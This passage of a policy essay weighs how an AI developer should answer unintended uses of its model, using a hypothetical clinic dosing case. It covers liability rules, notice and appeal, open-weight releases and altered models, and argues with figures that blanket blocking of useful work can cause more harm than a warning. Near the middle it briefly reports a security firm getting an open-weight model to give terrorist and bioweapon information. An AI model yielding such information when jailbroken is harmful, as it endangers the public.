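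Other senators have been negotiating a duty of care that covers only catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. The government could also block a release, and the company could challenge that in court, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Neither measure would apply to a dosing feature. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when its term ends in early January, so the sponsors may have to start again.

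Kierans and colleagues think AI companies should answer for misuse by others, just as the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for harm that outsiders cause if its security was inadequate. The analogy works well for stolen model weights but less well for misuse by customers. AI developers invite thousands of businesses to use their models and encourage them to find new uses, while a plant operator doesn't invite outsiders to use its reactor.

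Negligence is probably the best general rule for unintended uses, because a court can count the people a precaution would hurt as well as those it would protect. Under strict liability, a developer whose model is used for dosing advice would pay for the harm from wrong doses, but not for the harm to patients who would have benefited from correct ones if it hadn't blocked the use. It would therefore be tempted to block anything medical. Strict liability makes more sense for uses the developer promotes, since it can test them properly, insure against the risk and include the cost in its price.

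### The possible responses, from mildest to most severe

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the deployer | A credible sign of an error or a risky use | The deployer, which has to read an email and answer it |
| Change the instructions | A danger that users can avoid once they know about it | Users, who have more to read |
| Change the model | An error that engineers can reproduce | The developer, and customers whose products relied on the old behaviour |
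| Limit a function | Serious harm from one kind of use that a warning won't prevent | Everybody who was using that function safely |
| Suspend an account | Strong evidence of misuse, or a customer that refuses to deal with a serious danger | The customer, its staff and its own users |
| Withdraw the model | Serious harm across many uses that nothing narrower can stop | Every customer |

A developer doesn't have to try these in order. If it finds an extortionist, it should suspend his account at once, because a warning email would give him time to copy his files and open another account. In the dosing case, the developer should normally start by writing to the firm, because the firm may not know about the error and can reach the nurses when the developer can't.

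Changing the model to prevent one use can cause problems in others. For example, if the developer trains its model to avoid recommending doses, a hospital's letter-writing tool might start leaving patients' medicines out of their discharge letters. The developer should test such a change on other uses and tell customers about it before releasing it.

Withdrawing a model is rarely the right response to a single unintended use. It may be right if the model helps people make biological weapons and no filter reliably stops it, but it would be out of all proportion if the model gives bad advice on watering tomato plants.

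**Notice and appeal.** Developers will sometimes cut off the wrong people. In the earlier example of a billion users, the final list of suspected extortionists included about 10,000 innocent people. A developer that closes someone's account should at least tell them which rule it thinks they broke and how to challenge the decision.

The EU's Digital Services Act is a useful guide, even where it doesn't cover an AI company's service. Hosting companies must give reasons when they suspend a user for illegal content or a breach of their terms. Most larger online platforms must also let users complain about a suspension for at least six months afterwards, and can't leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software. An AI developer could follow the same rules without telling criminals exactly how it caught them.

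The developer should usually warn a business customer before suspending its account, early enough for the firm's own customers to make other arrangements. A sudden suspension can also be dangerous, for example if a clinic loses its dosing software during a night shift. If the danger is too urgent for advance notice, the developer can block the dangerous function immediately and leave the rest of the account running while the firm appeals. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear the appeal, preferably within days, because a small company may not survive a month without its product.

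### What the developer can still control

In its own app, a developer can use all six responses. Through an API, it can do nearly as much, but the clinic-software firm controls what the nurse sees. The developer can make the model include a warning in its answer, but the firm's software might show only the number. The developer could instead require the firm to display the warning to keep its access, and ask for a screenshot. It also has to remember customers on older versions, since fixing the newest model doesn't help a clinic that runs last year's.

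When a customer gets the model through a reseller, such as AWS with its Bedrock service, the developer has to persuade the reseller to question or suspend that customer. The two companies should agree in advance whom to call about a dangerous use and how quickly the reseller must respond.

**Open weights.** Meta's experience with Llama illustrates how little a developer can do after releasing a model's weights. Meta's usage policy prohibited military use, but in June 2024 Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, published a paper about ChatBIT, a military intelligence tool they had built on an early version of Llama. After Reuters reported this in November, Meta said the use was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also said that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so much in AI.

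Meta may well have been right about that, but it couldn't have done much in any case. It had no account to suspend and no way to update the researchers' copy. It could condemn the use, tell the US government what it knew, and end the researchers' licence, though that was unlikely to deter an army. It could also withhold the weights of later models. A few days after the report, Meta allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama, but this had no effect on ChatBIT.

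If the same thing happened with dosing, the developer could publish a warning, release a corrected version and ask the websites that host the old one to display a notice. Some clinics would see the warning. The developer's best chance to prevent harm is before release, so it should test an open-weight model more thoroughly than a hosted one for errors and misuse it couldn't correct later.

Developers may still have good reasons to release weights. According to 葉's report, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in a letter not to ban open-weight models, arguing that they strengthen defences and make AI more transparent. A hospital might also prefer a model it can run on its own computers, so that patients' records never leave the building. But the report also describes how Mindgard, a British security company, got the Chinese open-weight model Kimi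 K3 to produce dangerous information about terrorist plots and biological weapons. A developer that releases a model's weights can't count on its safeguards surviving.

Another company that retrains a developer's model can improve it, break it or remove its safeguards. If the company retrains it on the developer's servers, the developer can inspect the training data, test the result and refuse to run it. If the company has downloaded the weights, the developer may never see the altered version.

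Williams and colleagues set out three ways for policymakers to deal with altered models. They could regulate the companies that alter models, require the original developer to guard against dangerous alterations, or clarify existing law and publish voluntary guidance. Williams and colleagues expect that some rules for the original developer will be necessary, but warn that such rules could make developers too restrictive and that no developer can predict every alteration.

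A fair rule would assign responsibility according to where the fault came from. If the original model already confused "weekly" with "daily", its developer should warn the companies that built on it, whatever else they changed. If a company retrained the model on bad dosing data, that company should be responsible for the result. The AI LEAD Act would exempt the original developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a substantial modification, but only if the developer hadn't authorised or reasonably anticipated the change. People remove the safeguards from open-weight models so often that a developer would struggle to claim it hadn't anticipated this.

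### Choosing a response in the dosing case

Suppose the clinic-software firm's feature handles 20,000 queries a month, fewer than in the methotrexate example, and the model gets 2% of them, or 400, wrong. If clinicians miss 5% of these errors, 20 patients a month are exposed to a wrong dose, though not all of them will be harmed.

The developer is considering three responses:

- A warning beside each dose describes the mistakes the model tends to make. It halves the number of unnoticed errors.
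- A block stops the model from answering dosing questions. It prevents all 400 wrong answers but also removes 19,600 correct ones.
- A supervised version is available only to clinics where a pharmacist checks every dose. Clinics with half of the queries sign up, and the pharmacists catch nine in ten of the errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The other clinics lose the feature.

Clinicians who lose the feature still have to work out doses themselves, and they make mistakes too. Suppose one in 2,000 of those doses is wrong and reaches a patient.

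| Response | Patients exposed by the model | Patients exposed by clinicians' own errors | Total per month | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Warning | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Block | 0 | 10 | 10 | 19,600 |
| Supervised version | 1 | 5 | 6 | 9,800 |

The block does no better than the warning once the clinicians' own errors are included, although it looks like the safest choice if those errors are ignored. The supervised version exposes the fewest patients, but at two minutes each, 10,000 checks would take pharmacists about 330 hours a month.

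These results depend heavily on how often clinicians make dosing errors without the model. If they got one dose in 500 wrong, the block would expose 40 patients, twice as many as doing nothing, and the warning would be the best of the three. If they got only one in 20,000 wrong, the block would expose one patient and would narrowly beat the supervised version. The developer probably doesn't know this error rate, but clinics may, so it should ask them, along with what they would use if the model were blocked. If they would switch to a less accurate model, a block is even harder to justify.

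The type of error matters too. A slightly high dose of paracetamol will rarely hurt anyone, so a warning is enough. If the model sometimes gives ten times the right dose of morphine, the developer should block those answers at once, even if this leaves some other patients worse off. A block is also easier to justify if it is short. If engineers can fix the model in a week, clinics will lose about 4,500 correct answers instead of 19,600 every month.

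The developer should also check which queries produce the errors. Suppose children's doses make up a tenth of the queries but 90% of the wrong answers. Blocking only those queries would leave 40 wrong answers a month, two of which would go unnoticed. Clinicians would work out the 2,000 children's doses themselves and get one wrong, so three patients would be affected in total. Clinicians would also lose 1,640 correct answers, but the result is still better than any of the three original options. Children's doses are harder to work out by hand, but even if clinicians got one in 500 wrong, the total would be only six patients.

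At the very least, the developer should add the warning. If each wrong dose carries an expected loss of $10,000, preventing ten a month is worth $100,000 a month, and a few lines of text cost far less. But people tend to stop noticing warnings once they have seen them a hundred times. The developer can't tell from its logs whether a nurse noticed an error, so it needs clinics to report how many errors are still missed. If the firm refuses to show the warning or pass on the reports, the developer should block the feature, and suspend the account if the firm tries to bypass the block.

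The supervised version will take longer. The developer would have to drop the dosing exclusion from its usage policy and sell dosing openly to offer it. In the meantime, it can block children's doses and warn about the rest. If it decides not to offer dosing at all, it should enforce the exclusion against every customer and give the clinics enough notice to find a safe replacement.
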